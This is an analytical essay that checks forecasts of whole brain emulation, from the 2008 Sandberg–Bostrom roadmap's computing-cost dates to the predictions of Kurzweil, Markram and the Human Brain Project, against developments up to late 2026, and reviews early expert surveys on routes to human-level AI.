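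Another Manifold market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, covers the case in which human researchers have to do the work themselves. One participant, DanielEth, put the chance of emulation arriving before any other kind of AGI at around 3%, mostly on longer timelines, and the chance of it both coming first and arriving by 2053 at about 1%. The 1% figure doesn't answer the market's question, because it also depends on how likely AI progress is to be slow enough for emulation to come first. Someone who thought such slow progress unlikely could give the same 1% and still think emulation by 2053 fairly likely in a world without AGI.

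## How the 2008 roadmap's projections have fared

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2075 or 2125, but some of the dates in the 2008 roadmap have already passed. Most of these are dates by which computers would be cheap enough for emulation, because Sandberg and Bostrom had more data on computer prices than on their other inputs. The roadmap also includes claims about microscopes, small animals and when human emulation would arrive. Much of the evidence for checking the roadmap's claims comes from the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which Sandberg calls the most useful quantitative update he has seen on the roadmap.

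### From a level of detail to a date

Sandberg and Bostrom started with the number of parts a model must track at each level of detail. A level 4 model, for example, has about 10¹⁵ connections between neurons. To get the computing demand in FLOPS, they multiplied the number of parts by their estimates of how many calculations each part needs per update and how many updates per second the model needs to run as fast as a living brain. For memory, they multiplied the number of parts by the bytes needed to describe each one. A level 4 connection needs eight bytes, four of which record which neurons it joins, so the whole model takes 8,000 terabytes.

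The 2008 roadmap used past price trends to project the year when $1 million would buy enough memory or computing power for whole brain emulation. For computing power, it used two trends, one for supercomputers and one for ordinary commercial machines.

| Level | Memory needed | Memory costs $1 million | Computing needed | Computing costs $1 million (supercomputer trend) | Computing costs $1 million (commodity trend) |
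|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | 8,000 terabytes | 2019 | 10¹⁸ FLOPS | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10,000 terabytes | 2019 | 10²² FLOPS | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6, metabolome | 1 million terabytes | 2029 | 10²⁵ FLOPS | 2044 | 2087 |

A project with $1 billion could start earlier than one with $1 million, because it would not have to wait for prices to fall a thousandfold. That fall takes 14.4 years for memory. For computing, it takes 11.1 years on the supercomputer trend and 19.1 years on the commodity trend. A $1 billion project could afford the computer for a level 5 emulation in 2022 on the supercomputer trend, or in 2049 on the commodity trend.

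Sandberg and Bostrom called the dates in the table the earliest possible, assuming that somebody already has a complete scan and the right update rules. The table is wrong if the necessary computers still cost too much on the projected date, but a later arrival of emulation does not by itself prove it wrong.

Two of the roadmap's estimates of computing demand seem to contain errors. At level 4, it gives 10¹⁵ connections, 10 calculations per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOPS, not the 10¹⁸ it lists. At level 5, it gives 1,000 calculations per millisecond for each compartment of a neuron, but seems to apply that number to every tenth of a millisecond. The stated figures give 10²¹ FLOPS, not the 10²² it lists. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that they were aiming only for the right order of magnitude, and that a tenfold error would move a date by about five years.

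### The two computing trends

For the commodity trend, Sandberg and Bostrom used a historical data set of computer prices, adjusted for inflation. The number of instructions a computer could carry out per second, for each dollar of its price, had risen tenfold every 5.6 years. Emulation depends on floating-point arithmetic, which had improved slightly more slowly, so they allowed about 6.4 years for a tenfold gain in FLOPS per dollar. Their formula for the year t, in millions of FLOPS (MFLOPS), is:

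MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 × (t − 2007) / 5.6)

For 2026 this gives about 2.3 GFLOPS (billions of FLOPS) per dollar. But Sandberg and Bostrom's 95% range for the time a tenfold improvement takes is 3.5 to 8.7 years, so the 2026 figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to 140 GFLOPS per dollar.

The supercomputer trend comes from the TOP500, a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers that appears twice a year. Between 1993 and 2008, the machines on the list became ten times as fast every 3.7 years. The list doesn't include prices, so Sandberg and Bostrom took theirs from a single machine. This was Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which was the fastest in the world in June 2008. It ran at 1.026 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ FLOPS) and cost about $100 million. The formula is:

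MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008) / 3.7)

For 2026 this gives about 750 GFLOPS per dollar, more than 300 times the commodity figure.

The second formula wrongly treats an increase in speed as a fall in price. Supercomputers were getting faster partly because their processors were improving, but also because their builders were putting more processors into each machine, and the extra processors cost money. Sandberg and Bostrom knew that the number of processors was growing exponentially, and even warned that energy, cooling and space might soon limit this growth. But their price formula still counts all of the extra speed as better value for money.

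### Why the table says 2019

The supercomputer dates in the table have a separate problem, which is that they don't match the roadmap's own price formula. Buying 10¹⁸ FLOPS for $1 million means getting a million MFLOPS per dollar. Solving the formula for that price gives:

t = 2008 + 3.7 × log₁₀(1,000,000 / 10.26) ≈ 2026

The table has 2019. That date appears if the calculation starts from Roadrunner's total speed and ignores its price:

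t = 2008 + 3.7 × log₁₀(10¹⁸ / (1.026 × 10¹⁵)) ≈ 2019

The same calculation, rounded down to a whole year, reproduces all seven of the roadmap's supercomputer dates from level 4 to level 10, so Sandberg and Bostrom very likely produced them this way. The column shows when a machine in Roadrunner's class, costing about $100 million, would be fast enough, although it is labelled as the year when the computer costs $1 million.

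With a budget of $1 million, the price formula gives 2026 for level 4, 2041 for level 5 and 2052 for level 6, each seven or eight years later than the printed date. The commodity column's formula does reproduce the printed dates with the budget stated.

### What computing costs in 2026

djbinder's memo assumes that an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour. An H100 can perform about 67 trillion calculations a second on 32-bit numbers. A year's rent is about $17,500 and four years' rent is about $70,000, so treating either sum as the price of the chip gives between 1 and 4 GFLOPS per dollar. This is a crude way to price a chip, because rent also pays for electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. Still, the commodity formula's 2.3 GFLOPS falls inside the range, which is a good result for an 18-year extrapolation, though the wide uncertainty means that luck probably helped.

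The comparison depends on numerical precision. The TOP500's speed test, Linpack, uses 64-bit numbers, while AI companies mostly use 16 bits or fewer. At 16 bits an H100 is about 15 times as fast as at 32, which would raise the upper figure to about 56 GFLOPS per dollar. Gaming hardware is also much cheaper. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in 2025 at $1,999 and performs about 105 trillion 32-bit calculations a second, or roughly 50 GFLOPS per dollar.

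In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned a debate about whether graphics chips already cost as little as $0.20 per GFLOPS in 2008. They wrote that if emulations could run on such chips, the cost might fall by several orders of magnitude. A project that could use gaming cards would do better than the commodity formula predicts. However, an RTX 5090 has only 32 gigabytes of memory, so a human brain model would have to be spread over a huge number of cards.

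None of these prices is close to the supercomputer formula's 750 GFLOPS per dollar. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), LineShine, the world's fastest listed machine, runs at 2.198 exaflops, or 2.198 billion GFLOPS. The formula puts its cost at about $2.9 million. At $2 an hour per chip, that sum would rent enough H100s to match LineShine's speed for less than two days.

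Even ignoring price, supercomputers have improved more slowly than Sandberg and Bostrom expected. LineShine is about 2,100 times as fast as Roadrunner, or a tenfold gain every 5.5 years instead of every 3.7. On the old trend, the fastest machine would now run at nearly 100 exaflops. In 2022, Frontier became the first machine on the list to pass one exaflop, three years after the roadmap's date for level 4.

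Machines lower down the list have fallen even further behind the roadmap's projections. The roadmap has a separate formula for the 500th-fastest machine, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation project could easily get access to such a machine. The formula is labelled in FLOPS but only makes sense in MFLOPS, in which case it gives about 350 petaflops for 2026. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reports that the machine in 500th place reaches 2.857 petaflops, and that even the one in 12th place reaches only 342.6.

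This is partly because buyers now want different machines. Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. Shilov reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026) that AI data centres are taking much of the new hardware. 翁 quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. At 32-bit precision, that is about 10²¹ FLOPS, in theory enough to emulate a thousand human brains at level 4 but only a tenth of one at level 5.

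There is plenty of computing power for a level 4 emulation, but it is expensive. At 1 to 4 GFLOPS per dollar, the required 10¹⁸ FLOPS costs about $260 million to $1 billion. A government could afford that, but it is hundreds of times the $1 million that the roadmap's supercomputer trend implied, even with the date corrected from 2019 to 2026. The roadmap's date of 2042 for commodity hardware remains plausible.

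### The roadmap's other claims

The table below scores the roadmap's main claims as of late 2026.

| Claim | Due | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million buys the memory for level 4 or 5 | 2019 | It would have cost tens of millions | Missed |
| $1 million buys the computing for level 4, on the supercomputer trend | 2019 as printed, 2026 by the formula | It costs hundreds of millions | Missed |
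| $1 million buys the computing for level 4, on the commodity trend | 2042 | Prices are close to the trend | Not yet due |
| An electron microscope with 1,000 beams | About 2018 | The leading machines have 91 beams but scan faster than planned in short bursts | Partly met |
| No apparent obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation | 2008 | Researchers have built worm and fly models, but none is fully accurate | Right about attempting it |
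| Emulation at the level of neurons and synapses needs only "relatively modest" gains in microscope resolution | No date | Resolution is now good enough, but speed and chemical detail are not | Right, but resolution was the easier part |
| Emulations of simple mammals one to two decades before human emulation | About 2030 to 2040 | None yet | Not yet due |
| Human emulation possible before mid-century, if level 5 is enough | 2050 | None yet | Not yet due |

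The memory forecast required prices to fall to about ten cents a gigabyte by 2019. RAM cost a few dollars a gigabyte that year, so 8,000 terabytes would have cost more than $20 million. Hard disks were cheap enough, at a few cents a gigabyte, but they are far too slow to run a brain model from. In Sandberg and Bostrom's data, disk access took about 29 years to become ten times as fast.

The roadmap's claim about microscopes has held up better. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a scan would need a resolution of 5 nanometres in two directions and 50 in the third, which electron microscopes could already achieve in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers now usually ask for 10 to 20 nanometres. Higher resolution wouldn't make the images quicker to collect or add the chemical information they lack.

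In the 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that within ten years a microscope could scan with 1,000 electron beams at once, each capturing a million voxels a second, for a total of a billion. By 2015 the German company Zeiss had built a 61-beam microscope that approached this speed. Today's 91-beam machines can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, because each beam is about 40 times as fast as the roadmap assumed. But they average only 100 to 200 million over months of work, including pauses to change samples and make repairs.

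The 2008 roadmap's plan to scan a human brain would have used 1,000 microscopes and taken less than four years, assuming that only a tenth of the brain needed imaging at full resolution. At 200 million voxels a second, the same microscopes would take about 17 years under that assumption, and more than 170 years if the whole brain needed full resolution.

The roadmap also described a smaller project as potentially feasible in the near term. Researchers would slice 10 cubic millimetres of a cat's or monkey's visual cortex, trace more than a hundred neurons through it, and model how a few cells respond to lines at different angles. To save time, they would first image the whole block coarsely and then return to the slices containing the neurons they wanted. In 2025, teams mapping the mouse brain were still working towards their first volumes of that size. The largest piece they had finished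 reconstructing was one cubic millimetre, though they had mapped it far more densely than the roadmap's project required.

Sandberg and Bostrom said only that they saw no obstacle to *attempting* an invertebrate emulation, and they admitted in the same passage that scientists knew little about the wiring of even modestly complex animals. They were right that computing wouldn't be the problem. According to Schons's guide to the 2025 report, a modern laptop can comfortably run a model the size of an insect's brain.

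However, they seem to have reached this conclusion through another error. They estimated that the computing for a honeybee, with 950,000 neurons, would be affordable 51 years before the computing for a human on the commodity trend, or 30 years before on the supercomputer trend. These numbers match a calculation that divides 10¹⁴, a common estimate of the number of *synapses* in a human brain, by the number of *neurons* in a bee's. Using neurons for both gives 32 and 19 years. With a 32-year gap, $1 million would have bought the computing for a level 4 honeybee in about 2010 on the commodity trend, so the conclusion was only slightly premature.

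The projection of human emulation before mid-century still has 23 years to come true, but the roadmap's own figures supported it less than the wording suggests. On the commodity trend, which has proved much more accurate, the computing for level 5 would cost $1 million in 2068. Even with a budget of $1 billion, it would not be affordable until 2049. Current prices give a similar date for the $1 billion budget. At 1 to 4 GFLOPS per dollar, 10²² FLOPS would cost between $2.6 trillion and $10 trillion today, and if prices keep falling tenfold every 6.4 years, that will drop to $1 billion around 2050.

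These figures assume that the emulation runs as fast as a living brain, but a short demonstration could run more slowly. Running at a hundredth of natural speed would take a hundredth of the computing power, which would bring the $1 billion date forward to the second half of the 2030s.

### When cheap computers aren't enough

Mouse emulation is the clearest test of how useful these hardware dates are. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a mouse has 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so emulating one should need about a thousandth of the computing power. On the commodity trend, the hardware for a level 4 mouse emulation would become affordable in 2023. The supercomputer formula gives 2015, and the roadmap's printed dates imply 2008.

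All of those years have passed, and the computing power is available. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple model neurons takes about 0.1 petaflops and one to two terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, one of Nvidia's newer AI chips, is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. Holding the whole model would take four to seven chips, which many university laboratories could afford.

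Hardware has been fast enough to emulate a mouse brain for years, but nobody has done it because nobody has the necessary data. Researchers have reconstructed a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and they still can't reliably work out from its structure how each neuron behaves.

Sandberg and Bostrom were aware of this weakness. They sorted the technologies that emulation needs by who was likely to pay for them. Computers had a huge commercial market and a long record of steady improvement, so they were the easiest to forecast. Working out the properties of cells and synapses from images had few researchers and no market, and they described technologies of that kind as the hardest to forecast. The roadmap gives no dates for that work. Yet it still named computing power, along with funding for scanning facilities, as the factor most likely to hold back large simulations.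 (Sandberg's 2014 model of emulation timelines would treat the neuroscience as an uncertainty in its own right.)

The roadmap included one trend from biology. In 2003, scientists knew of 150 to 200 "orphan" receptors, which are proteins that seem to detect a chemical signal nobody has identified. They were matching seven or eight a year to their signals, and at that rate they would finish in about 2028 and discover around 50 new transmitters along the way. This trend covers only the identification of the chemicals, but building an emulation also requires knowing when and where each one is released and what it does to the cells it reaches. By 2025, researchers had tested sensors that could track only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of neuromodulators and neuropeptides in living brains.

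Some technologies without a trend line have improved much faster than computers. In 2008, tracing cell membranes by hand took one to two hours per cubic micron of tissue. If Schons's figure for PATHFINDER refers to an hour of human work, a person can now cover at least 67,000 times as much tissue per hour, while computing per dollar has improved roughly 700-fold on the commodity trend. Sandberg and Bostrom expected faster computers to remove this bottleneck eventually. Faster computers helped, but most of the gain came from neural networks that learned to trace cells, which nobody could have predicted from processor prices.

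FLOPS have turned out to be an incomplete measure of the hardware needed even to run a model. Each simulated neuron has to send signals to thousands of others, which may be stored on different chips, so processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware limits on models of mammal brains. Slow connections also made the Fudan University model run far below natural speed. Sandberg and Bostrom had thought even early emulations would probably run close to natural speed.

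LineShine, the fastest supercomputer available, reaches 2.198 exaflops on Linpack, a test that suits supercomputers unusually well. On a second test, which involves much more fetching of scattered data, it reaches 22 petaflops. That is 1% of its Linpack speed, but still the best result in the world. A brain model probably has more in common with the second test.

In the roadmap's data, memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years, but the time needed to access stored data took 18.9 years to improve by the same factor. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that updating everything in memory would therefore take longer and longer, and suggested using more processors, each with its own small memory. They didn't include this delay in their tables, so even the commodity dates may be too early for an emulation that has to run in real time.

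## How predictions of a reverse-engineered brain have fared

The 2008 roadmap mostly gave dates for hardware. Other people named a year for a reverse-engineered brain, which makes their predictions easier to score. The best known are Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 and led the campaign for the European Union's Human Brain Project. The Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov's 2045 Initiative also set dates for moving people into artificial bodies.

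| Prediction | Due | Result by late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due, looks about right | Machine learning, with little help from brain research |
| Kurzweil: accurate simulation of every brain region | Late 2020s | Not yet due, almost certain to miss | More data didn't quickly produce accurate models |
| Markram (2006): model of a small column of rat cortex | 2008 | Running by 2009 | Small target, based largely on his own laboratory's data |
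| Markram (2009): a human brain | 2019 | Missed | Too little data, and too little computing for the detail he wanted |
| Human Brain Project campaign: a human brain simulated in detail | 2023 | Missed | The same shortages, and a change of goals |
| Markram (2020): first draft of a whole mouse brain | 2024–2028 | Partly met | Rules filled in the missing data |
| Itskov: a human brain in a robot body | 2022–2025 | Missed | Nobody can keep a human brain working outside its body |

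### Kurzweil's two predictions

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that "we can expect computers to pass the Turing test" by the end of the 2020s, a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In that test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil also bet that a computer would pass by 2029.

In a Computerworld interview published by Computerwoche, he said that by the late 2020s people could expect "a very accurate detailed simulation" of every brain region, and called this a conservative forecast.

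The AI prediction has held up well, because language models already converse at least as well as most people. Seven years after Kurzweil's book came out, Hanson still estimated that AI would take centuries.

The brain prediction has up to three years left, but nobody has accurately simulated a fly's whole brain, let alone a person's. A lenient judge might count The Virtual Brain, a simulation program that the Human Brain Project helped develop, as fulfilling the prediction because it covers every region of the human brain. However, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) explain in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* that such programs use population models, which represent large groups of neurons together. These models need far less computing than models of individual cells, but they are not what Kurzweil described.

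Kurzweil expected AI to come from brain research. According to a review on the website Fourmilab, a later book of his argued that emulating the human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would give a machine human-level intelligence. He thought this would "first take place in 2029 and become routine in the 2030s". He was roughly right about when AI would arrive, but it did not come from brain research as he expected.

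Some of Kurzweil's statements don't clearly separate his prediction of a copied brain from his prediction of a machine as capable as one. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, O'Keefe (2013) asked him when people could build a functioning artificial brain. He answered that he had "consistently said 2029", then talked about emotional intelligence, so it is unclear which he meant. Two copies of a Wired story from August 2010 also give different dates. Ganapati's *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* puts a simulated brain a decade away, while Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010) has 2030 and two decades. The later date fits his other statements, so it would be unfair to count 2020 as a missed prediction.

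Kurzweil thought 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to emulate every region of the brain, a hundredth of the roadmap's figure for level 4. About 150 H100 chips can now do that at 32-bit precision, and together they rent for around $300 an hour.

He also said that the amount of data about the brain was doubling every year, and that researchers could quickly turn data about a region into a detailed mathematical model. Recording methods have improved more slowly. Schons writes that electrodes in the 1980s sampled about five cells 200 times a second, while microscopes can now record a million cells 20 times a second. That is a 20,000-fold gain in about 40 years, or a doubling every three years. Schons gives a thousandfold gain, which would be slower still. The total amount of data may have grown faster, because more laboratories are collecting it. But decades of work on the lobster's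 thirty-neuron ganglion have shown that even plentiful data doesn't quickly produce an accurate model.

### Markram's ten years

Markram was much more cautious at first. In May 2006 he described his plans for Blue Brain to an audience in Boston, and *Mind over matter* (Fitzgerald, 2006) quotes him as saying of a human brain model, "It may not be completed in our lifetime". His immediate goal was to model a neocortical column, a small cylinder of rat cortex containing about 10,000 neurons, within two years.

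By July 2009 the column was running, and Markram gave a TED talk called *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*. He told the audience that building a brain was not impossible and that "We can do it within 10 years". He said that if the project succeeded, he would send a hologram to talk to them. Fildes's BBC report, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, quotes him as saying "a human brain", while the transcript has only "a brain". The difference hardly matters, because he opened the talk by saying his mission was to model the human brain.

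Markram argued that simulating the neocortex required only "a handful of equations" and "a very big computer". Each neuron needed about one laptop's computing power, so the rat column needed 10,000 laptops' worth and a human brain would need 86 billion. He also described the human neocortex as about a million similar columns, so finishing a rat column seemed to complete much of the design work.

The Atlantic reviewed the prediction on its tenth anniversary and concluded, "He did not succeed." Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* (2019) excerpts the article.

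In *The Markram Interviews Part Three* (2020), Mackenzie asked Markram whether he had failed. Markram replied that his public claims were "vision statements", and that the media had confused them with the more specific milestones in his grants. He had also expected neuroscientists to start sharing huge amounts of data in standard formats, which happened much more slowly than he hoped. The human brain was not yet on Blue Brain's roadmap.

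The explanation about data is plausible and fits what other researchers say about the field. Blaming the media is less convincing, since he gave the ten-year forecast in his own talk.

### What Blue Brain produced

In 2015 the project published a first-draft reconstruction of a piece of young rat cortex with about 30,000 neurons. According to the abstract reproduced in Pharmaceutical Intelligence's *European Researchers Model the Human Brain* (2015), its simulations matched the results of several laboratory experiments, although the team had not adjusted the model to fit them. Later rat models reached 4.2 million neurons, which Schons puts at under 10% of the brain.

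In the 2020 interview, Markram promised a first draft of the whole mouse brain by 2024–2028. The Blue Brain Project closed at the end of 2024 and announced its success in *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*. It had detailed models for most of the mouse brain and simplified ones for less well-known areas. It described them as average models of mouse tissue, "not exact digital twins of a specific brain".

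The Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* lists 70 million modelled neurons, about as many as a mouse has, and 88 billion synapses. But in 2020 Markram gave the same synapse count for the 11 million neurons of the mouse neocortex alone, so the *Press Resources* figure probably leaves out the synapses in the rest of the brain. His team used sparse data about which areas connect to which to work out rules that predicted where the individual synapses would be, rather than tracing the connections in a real mouse.

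Blue Brain therefore came close to meeting its 2020 target by its own standards, but it did not produce a mouse emulation as Zanichelli and colleagues define one. The project also gave other researchers software for building model neurons, along with more than a million recordings of ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's electrical activity.

### The Human Brain Project

The formal plans for the Human Brain Project were more careful than Markram's talk. In an October 2010 proposal, its founders wrote that their main goal was to "pave the way to simulating the complete human brain". They also aimed to solve all the technological problems of simulating it down to the level of molecules. The public campaign went further, and the French site RT Flash reported that a supercomputer might simulate a human brain in detail by 2023.

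In 2013 the European Commission selected the project for a ten-year programme worth €1 billion. FLAG-ERA (2017) shows that only half of this was for the core project and the rest was for partner projects. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project eventually received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU funding, but the project's own figures include contributions from partners.

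In 2014 Markram and the other two members of the Human Brain Project's executive committee cut much of its research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left the project. On 7 July, more than 150 scientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They wrote that the project was "not on course", and criticised its narrow approach and poor management. They asked the Commission for a transparent and accountable review or, failing that, to give the money to other neuroscience research, and threatened to boycott the partner projects. Within weeks the letter had more than 700 signatures, according to Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014).

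The project's members said the letter "divides, rather than unifies" brain research and invited the critics to discuss their concerns, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. The Commission expected its existing review to deal with the complaints. A 27-person mediation committee then recommended that the project set concrete goals it could reach in the time available, reduce its activities, and bring back cognitive neuroscience. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger one, and Markram lost his leadership role.

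After that, the project concentrated on tools and infrastructure, and it ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain. By then, its researchers had mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions and built a detailed model of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons. A clinical trial had enrolled 356 people to test whether models of individual patients' brains could improve epilepsy surgery. The project also created EBRAINS, an online platform for sharing brain data and running simulations, which received another €38 million in 2024.

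Defenders judge the project by these results. Pipa and colleagues, who assessed it for the Commission, call its achievements impressive and say it established a new kind of digital neuroscience. They say its specific objective was shared computing infrastructure. That is fair to the project after 2015 but plays down what its founder had promised. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, told Scientific American that large projects can be worthwhile even if they mainly gather data. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, was less satisfied: "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

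### The 2045 Initiative

Smithsonian Magazine's *Building a Human Brain* reported in 2012 that Itskov hoped to transplant a human brain into a robot body within ten years and to create hologram-like bodies within thirty. These early goals had little to do with brain simulation. Itskov's initiative scheduled the transplant for between 2020 and 2025, but nobody has performed one.

The stage that resembles emulation, an artificial brain that could take over a person's mind, was predicted for between 2030 and 2035. That deadline hasn't passed, but the median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey gave emulation a 10% chance of arriving by 2075, 40 years after the end of that range.

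### What went wrong

Kurzweil, Markram and the Human Brain Project's founders all focused heavily on computing power. In their 2010 proposal, the founders asked for supercomputers at least a thousand times as powerful as the largest of the day, which ran at about two petaflops. LineShine, which now exceeds two exaflops, is that powerful, but no one has built the human brain simulation.

Computing power still limited the kind of simulation Markram wanted. In 2015 he told Scientific American that his rat model performed a billion calculations every 25 microseconds, and that a human brain would need a billion times as many. That comes to 4 × 10²² FLOPS, close to the roadmap's estimate for level 5 and far beyond any supercomputer. But faster computers would not have supplied the missing biological data. Blue Brain had to predict most of the wiring even for a mouse.

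The forecasters underestimated how hard it would be to get the right measurements and turn them into accurate models. This explains their missed predictions better than an obsession with hardware does, because they also considered data. The 2010 proposal included a facility for collecting it on an industrial scale, and Kurzweil thought it was already accumulating.

Neuron counts made progress look faster than it was. Blue Brain's simulations grew from 10,000 neurons in 2009 to 70 million in 2024, doubling about every 14 months. At that rate, they would reach the size of a human brain in about 2036. Yet the Fudan team had already simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, with estimated wiring, and nobody considers the problem solved. In Futurism's *Oversold Science*, the neuroscientist Anne Churchland says she can do her own work with models of hundreds of thousands of neurons, and that it isn't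 clear what 70 billion would add. Counting neurons helps explain why Markram thought he could scale up from one column, but it explains less of Kurzweil's mistake, because he extrapolated trends in data and computing power.

Fundraising probably encouraged Markram's optimism. His forecast went from "may not be completed in our lifetime" in 2006 to ten years in 2009, and his team applied for European funding in 2010. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved, doubts that the European Commission would have paid for the project without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". Still, the written proposal was more cautious than Markram's talk. Kurzweil, who didn't need a grant for a simulation project, made a similar mistake about brains.

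### Today's forecasters

These failures are weak evidence about other forecasts. There are only a few, and the two missed dates for a human brain both came from Markram or his campaign. People also remember bold predictions better than cautious ones.

Schons avoids some of the old mistakes by identifying data as the main bottleneck and treating the Fudan model's size as a poor guide to its accuracy. But he also hopes to infer what researchers can't measure, much as Blue Brain tried to reconstruct dense circuits from sparse data. His approach should be easier to check, because researchers could test the predictions on recordings the AI model hadn't seen.

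Schons also has a reason to be optimistic. His guide to the 2025 report discusses how supporters of brain emulation could attract funding, and his early dates depend on that funding. Markram's record is a good reason to give those dates less weight than the later ones in Schons's range. Schons's forecast of a fish or fly emulation within three to eight years should be a much better test, since its deadline would be about 2033 if somebody funded the work now.

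Kurzweil's record is more informative about whether AI or emulation will come first. He expected exponential progress to produce both by about the same date, but only AI has advanced on his schedule. AI developers can use extra computing power to train more capable models, whereas an emulation project with a faster computer still has to find out how the neurons work.

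## What AI experts said about the route to human-level AI

Kurzweil and Markram gave their own individual views, but since 2006 researchers have also polled groups of experts about how human-level AI would come about. Some of these polls included whole brain emulation as a possible answer. Most of the polls were small and informal, and hardly any included a direct question about whether emulation or AI built from scratch would come first.

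### Early conference polls

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50, fifty years after the summer workshop there that launched AI as a field. Participants used wireless voting devices to answer multiple-choice questions. The organisers never published the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reproduces the answers to three questions.

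One question was when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of 110 people, 46% said within fifty years, 40% said later and 14% said never. Of the 89 people who answered a similar question about the brain's basic operations, or "mental steps", 49% said within fifty years and 21% said never. The participants were much more doubtful about AI itself. Of 123 people, 19% thought machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence within fifty years, and 41% said they never would.

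It seems odd to expect the necessary understanding so much earlier than the machine. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports a possible explanation from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who suggested that some people took "every aspect" to include consciousness. He also pointed out that many of the voters were probably students. In any case, the questions were about understanding the brain, and the hope in the 2008 roadmap was that emulation could largely do without that understanding.

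A poll in January 2011 came closer to the point. The Future of Humanity Institute, which had published the roadmap, held a conference on machine intelligence, and about 41% of the participants filled in a questionnaire. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks. They then asked how similar the first one would be to the human brain. Of the 35 people who returned the form, 32 answered this question:

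- 8 chose "extremely close to biology", which the form explained as whole brain emulation or uploading.
- 12 chose "substantially inspired by biology".
- 12 chose "completely artificial", related to the brain as planes are to birds.

A quarter of the group thought emulation was the most likely route to human-level AI. With so few answers, the usual margin of error puts that share between about 13% and 42%, and Sandberg and Bostrom could not distinguish the result statistically from an even three-way split. They also warned that the participants had selected themselves. People who attend a conference run by the roadmap's publisher are more likely than most to take emulation seriously.

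The same participants could name a milestone that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. Eight of the 24 answers mentioned emulation, usually of an animal such as a dog or a monkey. One of those eight gave AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones as an alternative to uploading a mammal. AI has since come much closer to matching the best mathematicians than anyone has to emulating a dog.

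Sandberg and Bostrom compare their results with those of a survey at a 2009 conference on AGI, where emulation did not stand out. Only 21 people took part, and they strongly favoured designs that combined several methods.

### The survey of 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom ran the best-known survey on the route to human-level AI. They approached four groups, and 170 of the 549 people responded.

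| Group | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% |

The questionnaire described "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. It asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to it, and respondents could choose any number of 17 options. The table shows some of the results.

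| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that join abilities such as memory and planning in one system) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists discover in the brain | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
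| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

The 29% is the share of respondents who selected emulation, not an estimate of the chance that it comes first. Someone who, like Bostrom, expected emulation research to teach AI developers a few useful techniques could have selected it while being sure that no emulation would arrive before AI. The percentages for all 17 options add up to about 474%, so the average respondent chose nearly five, and emulation received only about 6% of all selections.

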